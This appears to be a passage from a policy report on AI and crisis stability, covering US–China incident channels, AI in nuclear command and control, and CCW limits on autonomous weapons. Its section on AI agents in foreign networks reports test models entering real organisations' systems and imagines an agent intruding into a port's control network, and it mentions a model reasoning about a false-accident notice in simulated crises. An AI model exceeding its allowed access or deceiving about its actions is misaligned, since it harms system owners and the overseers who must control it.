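It is also unclear where in government the channel belongs. It came out of trade talks that the Treasury led on the American side, but the incidents most likely to start a war involve armed forces. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two militaries have separately undertaken to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If an autonomous vessel fired on a patrol boat, officials would need to know which of the two arrangements applies, so they should decide that in advance.

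### Proposals that would fill the gaps

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Shortly before the September summit, two of its participants published proposals that would supply some of the missing parts. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, which a government could use to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Like Deeks and colleagues, Jiang worries that automatic responses to cyberattacks could escalate before people can intervene, AsiaOne reports.

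The last of these, "still under investigation", may be the most useful. A government that must choose between confessing and denying will often say nothing until it is sure, but this option lets it say something true in the first hour. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same phrase for different levels of autonomy.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that both countries give only humans the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. This limit on conduct would also make notices easier to interpret. If both sides observe the rule, an agent that breaks into a power grid on its own initiative is more likely to have malfunctioned, whereas under looser rules it might be working as intended. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

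The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the defence analyst Paul Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement in 2021, modelled on the 1972 naval agreement. Besides requiring notices, the 1972 agreement restricts how captains behave, for instance by forbidding them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. A version for autonomous systems would set out how uncrewed ships and aircraft act when they meet a rival's forces, so that a crew facing a machine knows what to expect. In the patrol-boat case, it might have required A's vessel to broadcast a warning and hold its fire for a fixed interval, giving the crew time to explain about the fishing net.

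Rules for machines would have to be more exact than rules for human captains, because two programs may not be able to improvise their way out of a misunderstanding. Exact rules are also easier to exploit. If one state knows that another's autonomous vessels react only to boats within 500 metres, it can keep its boats at 510 metres and crowd them all day. That would be a nuisance, but much less serious than a clash that killed sailors.

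### An AI agent in a foreign network

The channel will most likely first be used for an accident during a test, because such accidents have already happened. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed in 2026 that models under test had entered real organisations' systems.

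Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, on a simulated network. A setup error also gives the agent access to the internet. At 20:00 it enters the control network of a Chinese port. The company notices at 22:00 and shuts the agent down.

The US government should report the intrusion, because China mainly wants to know whether Washington ordered it, and a company cannot answer for Washington. The 1986 convention on nuclear accident notification similarly requires a state to report accidents at private plants under its jurisdiction as well as at its own. But the government can report only what it knows, so domestic law must require the company to inform it. In China, an office staffed around the clock should receive the notice and pass it to the port's engineers immediately. Otherwise the warning could fail to reach them, as Norway's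 notice of a 1995 rocket launch failed to reach Russia's radar operators.

A workable rule would require a notice when the agent gains access to a non-public system in the other country. Not every contact with a foreign computer deserves one, since automated programs probe machines all over the world every day. The Medicare case would have required a notice, although it apparently harmed no patients. Reporting harmless incidents has some value because it gives both offices practice before a serious one.

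The time limit for notifying China should start when the company finds out about the intrusion, at 22:00. If it started only when the government found out, the company could wait a week to tell the government and the United States would still meet the deadline. Allowing one hour for the company and one for the government would get the first notice to Beijing by midnight. Two hours should be enough to confirm that the agent belonged to the company, and it is about as long as Albania had in 1946. If the agent is still running and nobody can stop it, the notice should go immediately. If China discovers the intrusion first and asks about it, the United States should answer within the same two hours, even if it can say only that it is checking.

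The first notice should give the times, the internet addresses the agent used, the machines it reached, whether it has stopped, and whom to call. A fuller report on the cause can follow within 30 days. Neither needs to explain how the model works, because the port can clean its machines without that information.

China's engineers can check the times and addresses in the notice against the port's own records, and whether the activity stopped when the notice says it did. They cannot check that the intrusion was an accident, and their best evidence on that point is the timing of the notice. Suppose that China, knowing only about the intrusion, would put the probability of a US government operation at 75% and of an accident at 25%. Suppose also that the United States sends an unprompted notice after 60% of accidents, because companies do not detect the rest, but after only 5% of deliberate operations,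 because the target would learn from a notice where to look. An unprompted notice then divides the odds of a deliberate operation by twelve, from 3:1 to 1:4, which lowers the probability to 20%.

If no notice comes, the odds that the incident was deliberate rise to about 7:1, a probability of 88%. China then complains, and the United States replies that it was an accident. It would say this after 90% of real accidents, but also after perhaps 60% of deliberate operations, since the excuse now has no downside. The probability therefore falls only to 83%. These figures are invented, but they show why a late explanation is weak evidence of an accident. They also show a drawback of having a channel, because a company that fails to detect its own accident makes its country look guiltier than if nobody had expected a notice.

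### Could a false notice cover a real attack?

A state that plans an attack could report it as an accident to make the victim hesitate. One of the models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises produced reasoning about a similar tactic. A government can claim an accident without a channel, so the channel increases this risk only if it makes the claim more persuasive.

An attacker would gain little by sending a detailed notice to disguise the operation it describes. Accurate details of the addresses and machines involved would help the victim remove the intruder, and the port's engineers would probably catch false ones by checking their records. An attacker could deceive more effectively by reporting one intrusion truthfully while nine others continue, or by asking for patience while the damage spreads. China can guard against both by letting a notice delay its retaliation but never its defence.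 It should disconnect the port's network and search for other intrusions as it would have without the notice. The agreement should state that a notice does not oblige the receiver to stand down.

Some risk remains, because delaying retaliation can be harmful. Suppose that over the years China receives 20 honest notices and one false one. If it believes them all, it is fooled once, whereas if it believes none, it wrongly retaliates 20 times. Believing them is better unless being fooled once is more than 20 times as bad as one wrongful retaliation. Being fooled about an intrusion at a port is almost certainly not that bad, since China can still respond a week later with its forces intact.

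A country that waits an hour after detecting an intrusion into its missile-warning network could lose the ability to retaliate, so a cautious government may give even an honest notice from the other country little weight. Both countries would be safer if neither let AI agents attempt such intrusions, and if developers could test them only on computers with no connection to the outside world.

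## Keeping AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn a government of attack, carry its orders to nuclear forces and stop those forces from acting without orders. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the combination of AI and nuclear weapons is much more likely to contribute to a global catastrophe than autonomous weapons are. AI is more likely to enter early in the process, where it affects what the decision-maker believes, than to launch missiles by itself, which is the scenario most people picture. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found that scenario relatively easy to disavow.

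### From the sensor to the order

A decision to retaliate begins with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch. Ground radars pick up the missile some minutes later, once it rises above their horizon. Software turns these signals into a warning. Officers assess whether the warning is real, and advisers present the leader with options. If the leader decides to retaliate, the command system sends an authenticated order to the crews who fire the weapons. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than 15. After detection and assessment, the leader may have under ten minutes to decide.

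AI is closest to use at the warning stage. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to filter out false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of earlier ones, or detect a faulty sensor.

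For the assessment stage, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Assessing a launch is harder than detecting one. Agahi points out that software may be good at detection, but judging whether a launch is a threat requires an understanding of the political and military situation that the software may lack.

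Advisers could also ask a language model to summarise intelligence, predict the rival's reaction or draft options, even though models' recommendations in simulated crises have been unstable. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that such systems could amplify leaders' cognitive blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. At the last stage, software could update target plans or choose the route for sending an order. A rival could also use AI to try to break into the systems used at any stage.

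A rule requiring "human control over the decision" covers only one step in the process that leads to a nuclear launch. Suppose that one program classifies a flash as a missile, another rates an attack as 95% likely, and a third ranks retaliation first among four options. The president has six minutes to decide and approves retaliation. The state has complied with the rule, even though software supplied almost everything the president knew.

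### What a single alarm means

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were already tense, because three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether an attack had begun, though he could not launch anything himself. He told them that the system had malfunctioned.

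Petrov later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and that he distrusted a system that had only recently entered service. He made his report before ground radars could have confirmed an attack. The radars never detected any missiles, because the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket exhaust.

Petrov was right to doubt the alarm even if Oko was usually reliable. Suppose the chance of an attack being under way during any one check is 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks when there is no attack. In ten million checks, the system would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms. Only 990 of the 10,989 alarms would be real, so a single alarm would imply about a 9% chance of attack.

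A second, independent sensor of the same quality changes this dramatically. If it also raises an alarm, the chance of an attack rises to about 99%. If it shows nothing, the chance falls to about 0.1%. The results also depend on how likely an attack seemed beforehand:

| Chance of attack before the alarm | After one alarm | After a second alarm | After a clear second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 99% | 0.1% |
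| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 9% |

These rates are invented because governments keep the real ones secret. The bottom row resembles a severe crisis, in which leaders already half expect an attack. One alarm raises their estimate of the chance of an attack above both thresholds for striking in the earlier example, 30% and 60%, and a second reading that shows no attack brings it back below both. The second check is therefore most valuable in a crisis, when leaders will feel the most pressure to skip it.

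Requiring a human signature does not change any number in the table. A person improves the decision only if they have information that the sensor does not provide, or time to find it. Petrov had such information. If he believed that so few missiles would appear in 2% of real attacks and half of false alarms, that alone would have cut the probability of a real attack from 9% to 0.4%. Someone with no such information and no time can only repeat the machine's report. A rule that protects time for a second check may therefore prevent more mistaken launches than a rule that requires a signature, although the two work best together.

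The check must also be independent. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip at the US warning centre produced reports of a growing Soviet missile attack, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers contacted the radar and satellite sites directly and learned that the sites had detected nothing. This check would have failed if the fault had also affected the sites' reports. Suppose that a single AI system processes the data from both sensors, and that when its first alarm is false, the check has a 50% chance of producing a second false alarm. In the table's top row, two alarms would then imply only a 16% chance of attack, but the officers would probably think an attack was almost certain.

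### What governments have promised

No treaty keeps AI out of nuclear command and control. States have made political statements and passed one weak statute, and these cover different parts of command and control. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) quotes the main statements.

| Text | Key wording | Legal force | What it covers |
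|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK and French statement, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Political commitment | Warning to order |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political commitment | Decision |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when forces carry out the president's decision | Statute, but only a statement of policy | Mainly the order |
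| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications | Recommendation | The whole chain |
| US bill on autonomous launch, introduced in 2023 | No federal money for nuclear launch by an autonomous system without "meaningful human control" | None, since Congress has not passed it | Choice of targets and launch |

The 2022 statement goes further than the Biden–Xi one because it also covers missile warnings, which are plainly critical to "informing" a decision. But it does not define involvement, and an officer who always accepts what a screen shows is arguably involved. The Biden–Xi statement is narrower but includes China, so two rivals have accepted the same wording. Critics are right that it does not cover decision-support systems, but it does rule out the one arrangement in which nobody could stop a false alarm from leading to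 a launch.

Donald Trump and Xi may since have agreed on something broader that covers conventional attacks as well as nuclear ones. After they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But this is Bessent's account, and neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding is also weaker in one respect, because a person can be involved in an operation without controlling it.

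Section 1638 of the US defence act is formally binding but does little. It declares a policy about what AI "should not" do, without penalties or spending restrictions, so a court would have little to enforce. Its phrase about human action concerns what happens after the president has decided, and the section does not cover software that persuades a president to give the order. It does protect the checks that confirm an order is genuine, which matters if AI can imitate a commander's voice.

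The stalled bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would be harder to ignore because it would cut off funding. Senator Edward Markey and several members of the House introduced it in April 2023. It would forbid federal spending on an autonomous system that launches a nuclear weapon, or selects targets for one, without meaningful human control. It would not affect AI used for warning or advice either.

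Resolution 80/23 has the widest scope but the least support from the states that matter most. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It "demands" human control, but the Assembly cannot bind states on this question. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines under which AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The preamble warns of "shortened action and response windows", but none of the resolution's requests would protect the time available for decisions.

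Every nuclear-weapon state abstained or voted against the resolution (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026). Klare reports that the United States and Russia opposed it. Some of these governments had already made much the same promise in their own statements. They may have objected to the resolution's demand because it covers the whole command system, or to the repeated references to eliminating nuclear weapons. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) blames rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with nuclear weapons and those without.

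### Russia and the other nuclear-armed states

The resolution names four states that have affirmed human control: China, the United States, France and the United Kingdom. Russia has published no comparable pledge, and it inherited Perimeter, the system that comes closest to automatic retaliation. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, in the 1980s. Once leaders had activated it in a crisis, it monitored for nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the high command. If it detected both, a small crew in a protected bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast the order to fire to the surviving missiles. The process still involved people, but they would have had to rely almost entirely on the system's information.

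North Korea has moved in the opposite direction from the pledges. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. The law does not specify that a machine would launch the strike, and officers with advance orders could do it. But a cyber intrusion into that system by someone else's AI agent could still be extremely dangerous.

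Pakistan endorsed the 2024 Blueprint for Action, which supports human control of nuclear decisions. India did not endorse it and appears to have made no equivalent promise. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly make such a promise publicly. The lack of a promise from India is serious because missile flight times between India and Pakistan are shorter than between any other nuclear rivals.

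### The end of New START and the failed 2026 conference

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026). Trump had turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits while the two sides worked out a new framework. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), no negotiations on a replacement are under way.

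The loss of New START makes false alarms more dangerous, even though the treaty contained no rules on AI. It provided for inspections and regular data on missiles and bombers, which gave each side reasons to think that an attack was unlikely. Much of this had already stopped by 2023, when Russia suspended its participation. If growing mistrust raises the estimated chance of an attack before any alarm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm implies a 50% chance of attack instead of 9%. The treaty also barred each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to monitor compliance, a ban that has now lapsed.

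The members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which almost every country has joined, met in New York in April and May 2026 for their five-yearly review. They failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row, even though the chair had cut the draft to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House. The conference would have been an obvious place for all five nuclear-armed members, including Russia, to adopt a common sentence on human control.

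Those five states have a smaller forum of their own. Their officials met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, but no government has publicly described the outcome, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). France, which chairs the group, had wanted it to discuss ways to reduce strategic risks, which could include AI. Then on 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". They set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

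Perry World House is nevertheless fairly hopeful, suggesting that agreements on AI in nuclear systems may have more potential than other agreements on either AI or nuclear weapons. It argues that an agreement made now would stay relevant for years, despite the common criticism that AI changes too fast for diplomacy, because armed forces absorb new technology slowly. Another reason for hope is that no government wants to start a nuclear war because of a software error, whereas a limit on warheads requires a state to give up something it wants.

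### Rules that would cover more of the chain

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The most urgent may be a ban on interference with nuclear command and warning systems, because a government whose warning screens go blank may conclude that an attack has begun. Melanie Sisson proposes that only humans be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on such systems. This would stop an AI agent from launching one on its own initiative, but a general could still order one. A stronger rule would ban these attacks whether a human or an AI started them.

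A new agreement could build on the US–Soviet accidents agreement of 1971, which has no end date and requires each side to notify the other if it detects signs of interference with its warning systems that could lead to nuclear war. The 1971 agreement does not ban the interference. A new one could, but it would have to identify the protected systems, and governments don't want to show their rivals where those systems are. They could begin with large radars and warning satellites, whose locations are already known.

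Two problems would remain. Intelligence agencies want to spy on these networks, and the victim cannot easily tell a spy's software from the first stage of an attack. Some warning satellites also support conventional operations, so a state losing a conventional war would be tempted to disable them. Banning spying inside these networks too would be safest, but governments are least likely to accept that part.

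Rules on independent warning channels would deal with errors inside a state's own system. Such a rule could require two kinds of sensor, such as an infrared satellite and a ground radar, to detect an attack before anyone reports it to the leader as confirmed. US forces have long followed a similar principle. Because of AI, the rule must also require different software for each channel, preferably trained on different data. Officers should also be able to see the raw readings, as they did in 1980.

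Rivals could even supply each other with missile-warning data. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share this data, but it never opened. If a Russian officer could see that American satellites had detected no launch, that would be useful evidence that no attack was under way. It would not be conclusive, because the United States would have a strong reason to falsify the data during a real attack.

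A minimum decision time is the hardest rule to design. A state could promise not to launch until a second sensor has reported. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, waiting for radar confirmation would probably still leave a few minutes to decide. A missile fired from a nearby submarine, or between India and Pakistan, might land before the confirmation came. The state would then be promising to absorb the first strike, and only a state confident that its forces would survive could accept that. Such a rule therefore depends partly on limiting the AI that tracks submarines and mobile launchers.

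A more modest version of the rule would cover only the time that AI saves. If new software cuts the processing of a warning from four minutes to one, the officers who check the warning would get the other three, and the leader would not have to decide any sooner. This would leave a state no worse off than it is now. A leader could override the rule in an emergency, but crews who have practised it for years would expect a second report and probably ask why there wasn't one.

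Rules could allow decision-support software to present evidence but not give advice. The software might be allowed to show which sensors raised an alarm, how often each has been wrong, and what would have to be true for the alarm to be false. It would not be allowed to recommend a nuclear strike or rank the options. The choice of what to display can still influence a leader, but people would at least be responsible for proposing a strike.

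Governments can also examine their own nuclear weapons systems without waiting for a treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to carry out a fail-safe review that takes account of AI. Reviewers would look for ways an error, an intrusion or a false order could lead to a launch. States could keep the findings secret but tell their rivals that they had done the review and which kinds of failure it covered.

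### Promises that nobody can check

The obvious objection to these pledges is that outsiders cannot check whether a state keeps them. States will not let inspectors examine the software in their nuclear command posts, and methods of checking software remotely are immature. A promise to keep humans in control could therefore lead a rival to trust a dangerous system.

How serious this is depends on what a state would gain by cheating. A state might automate retaliation to make its threat more believable, because its leader could not then decide against retaliating. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. But a threat works only if the other side knows about it, so a state that automated its forces for this purpose would have to break its promise openly.

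Secret automation can have a different purpose. The Soviet Union told its rivals almost nothing about Perimeter. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, argued that it made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation even after their deaths could wait to see whether a doubtful warning was real. If Yarynich was right, a ban on every form of automatic retaliation could make a frightened government more likely to launch on warning. A pledge should at least forbid letting any machine start a nuclear exchange on the basis of sensors alone, since neither purpose requires it.

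Even an unverifiable pledge can influence the state that makes it. Officers can cite it when a contractor offers to remove a manual step, and legislators can ask how a new system complies with it. It will reassure rivals less. Governments should treat the pledge mainly as protection against their own errors, and should not relax their forces because another state has signed it.

### Could AI make warnings safer?

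The best argument for using AI in early warning is that it may prevent false alarms. Faulty equipment caused several past alarms, and software that recognises a failing sensor could have caught some of them. A rule that excluded AI from the whole command system might therefore leave states with more false alarms. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks.

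AI could make warnings of an attack more reliable, but commanders could easily lose that benefit by trusting it too much. Suppose that AI cuts the false-alarm rate tenfold, from 0.1% of quiet checks to 0.01%. In the top row of the table, the chance that a single alarm meant a real attack would rise from 9% to 50%, which is much better evidence but still no basis for a nuclear launch. If commanders trusted the new system so much that they stopped waiting for the second sensor, they would act on a false alarm once in 10,000 quiet checks. Under the old system, two independent sensors would both be wrong only once in a million checks, so a mistaken launch would become a hundred times more likely.

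The improvement may also disappear when it is most needed. Developers can train warning software on test launches and simulations, but not on real nuclear attacks. The alignment of satellite, sun and cloud that caused Oko's false alarm would probably have been missing from any training data, and software can report high confidence even when an input is unlike anything it was trained on. An enemy could also corrupt the data, a danger that many experts and former officers have raised, according to Klare.

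US forces used AI to speed up targeting in the war against Iran. On 28 February 2026, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi presents the strike as an example of what can happen when forces rely on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. Planners of conventional strikes usually have more time to assess a target than a warning crew has to assess an incoming missile.

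A ban on AI in early warning would go too far, but the law should not let a nuclear force drop a check because its software has improved. A force that installs a program to filter out false tracks should still have to wait for radar to confirm a warning.

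## International limits on autonomous weapons

Autonomous drones and ships could easily be involved in the smaller clashes that could lead to nuclear war, and a rule that keeps AI away from nuclear launch decisions does not cover those clashes. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons which cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Separate protocols cover particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

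On 4 September 2026 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) adopted a report that sets out elements of a possible agreement. Most of these elements would protect civilians. A few would also make accidental escalation less likely, but the talks have largely neglected limits designed to reduce that risk.

### The two tiers

The report follows what diplomats call a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons completely and allows the others under certain conditions. Both tiers depend on what counts as an autonomous weapon. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the definition the experts settled on: "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to find, choose and attack a target by itself, with deadly results.

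According to a United Nations transcript of the group's last day, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, interpreted the definition as depending on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. On that reading, it covers a drone sent to look for tanks in general, but apparently not one sent against a particular formation that people have already identified. Earlier drafts also required a weapon's components to be "functionally integrated". EJIL: Talk! warns that without those words, a sensor or an analysis program could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can feed data to one.

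The first tier prohibits very little that was lawful before. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, banned the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that nobody could use in compliance with humanitarian law. It also banned using them "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited". An example would be a swarm that keeps learning in flight, so that its commander cannot predict what it will hit. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the main benefit of the ban is clarifying how that rule applies to autonomous weapons. Türkiye joined the consensus only on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations.

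Under the second tier, people must exercise enough judgement and control over the remaining weapons to keep their use lawful. To achieve this, the December draft said states should limit a weapon's types of target, how long it operates, the area it covers and how many attacks it can carry out by itself. It said states should also be able to deactivate the weapon, or build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself.

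The experts weakened the text before they adopted it. According to the transcript of a September preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on human control. France listed several missing elements, including limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters.

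The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants two rules that would go beyond existing law and were not in the July draft of the report. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because a machine may not recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. It would also restrict other autonomous weapons to striking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, because other objects can stop being lawful targets between the launch and the strike. For instance, a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the afternoon.

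### What each restriction would do in a crisis

Limits on target type mainly protect civilians. A navy's patrol boat is a military objective by nature, so the ICRC's second rule would not have stopped State A's drone from firing on State B's boat. The rule could steer autonomous weapons towards the most dangerous targets, since missile launchers and early-warning radars are also military objectives. The ban on targeting people would do more to prevent escalation, at least on land. An automatic gun on a border would not be allowed to shoot a lost soldier, and wargames suggest that governments react much more strongly to deaths than to wrecked machines. The ban would help less at sea, because a drone that aims at a boat can still kill the crew.

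Limiting how long a weapon can operate autonomously helps in two ways. It leaves less time after launch for civilians to enter the area or for political orders to change. A drone launched at 17:00 to hunt for six hours could still be attacking five hours into a ceasefire that began at 18:00. A time limit also reduces mistaken attacks. Suppose State A has 40 armed vessels, each of which wrongly opens fire on average once in 10,000 hours of autonomous operation. If all of them can fire on their own around the clock, State A should expect about 35 mistaken attacks a year. If commanders allow autonomous firing for only two hours a day, it should expect about three. In a crisis, though, commanders would want to leave autonomous firing on, and a two-hour limit would not slow a firefight that lasts 20 seconds.

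How much a limit on an autonomous weapon's operating area reduces the risk of war depends on where the state draws the perimeter. Excluding towns and shipping lanes protects civilians, but a state could do this and still draw the perimeter along its rival's coast.

A limit on the number of attacks may do the most to stop one error from growing into a crisis, because several mistaken shots close together can look like the start of a campaign. But the December draft refers to the number of attacks by a weapon, not by a fleet. If a faulty update reaches 40 vessels and each may fire once, they can still fire 40 missiles. A better rule would apply to the whole fleet, so that after the first autonomous shot, every vessel in the area would need human approval to fire. An enemy could exploit this by provoking a shot with a decoy, so the navy would need enough operators on duty to take over.

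The ability to deactivate a weapon is useful mainly after the first shot. It lets State A assure State B that the firing has stopped, and B can check whether the drones return. It cannot prevent the first shot if a vessel fires two seconds after classifying a target, because nobody can intervene that fast. An enemy can also jam the radio link used to send the deactivation command. The GGE on LAWS draft called for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction, so a state could comply even if nobody could recall its weapon.

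### What the talks leave out

These gaps exist because the talks are about humanitarian law, which protects people once an armed conflict has begun. A drone that always recognises warships, never hits a civilian boat and switches off on command would satisfy every condition in the draft, but it could still start a war by sinking a warship in peacetime. The draft's definition covers systems that can kill, so it may also leave out drones built only to destroy other drones, or software that attacks computer networks.

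Testing requirements do not solve the problem either. Engineers can test a drone in bad weather or among fishing boats, but not against a rival's secret software. Two programs that each work as intended can together produce a result nobody wanted. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found a textbook about flies on sale on Amazon for more than $23 million. One seller's program had been setting its price at about 1.27 times a competitor's, while the competitor's program kept its price just below the first seller's, so each round raised both prices by about 27%.

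Weapons could interact in the same way. Suppose each side's vessels answer an attack with 20% more force than they received. After ten replies, the force has grown about sixfold. The two governments would have ten hours to stop the exchange if officers spent an hour on each reply, but only 20 seconds if the vessels replied on their own every two seconds.

Cheap mass production makes such encounters more common. If A and B each keep 10 armed drones over the same strait, 100 pairs could clash. With 100 drones each, there are 10,000 such pairs. If every pair is equally likely to clash by mistake, fleets ten times as large will have a hundred times as many clashes. Most would probably be minor, because governments often tolerate the loss of a drone, but in any of them a stray missile could hit a crewed ship.

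The United States came closest to addressing this at the September meeting. Its delegate suggested, as a confidence-building measure, that states voluntarily exchange information about how they apply humanitarian law to autonomous weapons. Such exchanges could make a rival's weapons a little easier to predict, but they would not restrict what the weapons do.

### Limits designed to prevent escalation

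States could keep autonomous weapons out of the places where a mistake would be most dangerous. India and Pakistan agreed in 1991 that their combat aircraft would not fly within 10 km of each other's airspace. North and South Korea agreed in 2018 on no-fly zones along their border that covered drones as well as crewed aircraft. A new agreement could ban armed drones within, say, 50 km of a disputed border. Including remotely piloted drones would make the ban simpler, because the other side cannot see whether a person controls the weapon. Both sides would also have to limit crewed patrols, which might otherwise replace the drones.

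A zone gives each side more time. A drone flying at 200 km/h takes 15 minutes to cross 50 km, which is long enough for officers to call their counterparts. A supersonic missile takes about a minute, so a zone offers little protection against one. Zones can also collapse when relations worsen. South Korea suspended the Korean no-fly zones in November 2023 after the North launched a spy satellite, and the North then abandoned the whole agreement.

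Exclusion zones around nuclear forces would reduce L, the loss a state expects if it waits and its rival attacks. For example, a ban on uncrewed submarines within 100 km of missile submarine bases would make it harder to follow missile submarines out of port. The state with the better tracking technology would give up more, so it would probably want something in return. Exclusion zones do not work for submarines on patrol or for mobile launchers, because a state would have to reveal where they are to set the zone.

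A ban on automatic retaliation would deal more directly with the 20-second exchange. It could let a machine shoot down an incoming missile but require a human order before it fires on the ship that launched the missile. Navies use automatic guns such as the American Phalanx for missile defense, and they would reasonably refuse to give them up. If both sides followed the rule, their vessels would intercept what they could and then wait for a human order before firing back, so the force used would not grow with each reply.

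Negotiators would have to define self-defence narrowly. Türkiye said on the record in September that the experts' text does not rule out autonomous functions for self-protection if a person has approved the mission parameters beforehand. State A could describe its drone's shot at the patrol boat in those terms, since its programmers had set the drone to fire on craft that seemed about to attack.

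The drawback is that a navy may lose vessels while an officer decides. Losing uncrewed vessels costs money but no lives, so the navy can usually accept the risk of waiting. But it might lose its entire fleet in a large surprise attack, and a state that fears this will want an exception. The agreement could let a senior commander suspend the rule for a fixed period once a war has clearly begun.

Caps on numbers would address mass deployment. In the example of the strait, halving both fleets would cut the number of possible pairs to a quarter. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe is a precedent. It limited NATO and the Warsaw Pact to 20,000 tanks each and led to the destruction of tens of thousands of weapons. But tanks are large and come from a few factories. Ukraine made more than a million drones in 2024, many in small workshops from civilian parts, so a cap on the total would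 be hopeless. Caps make more sense for armed uncrewed ships, submarines and large aircraft.

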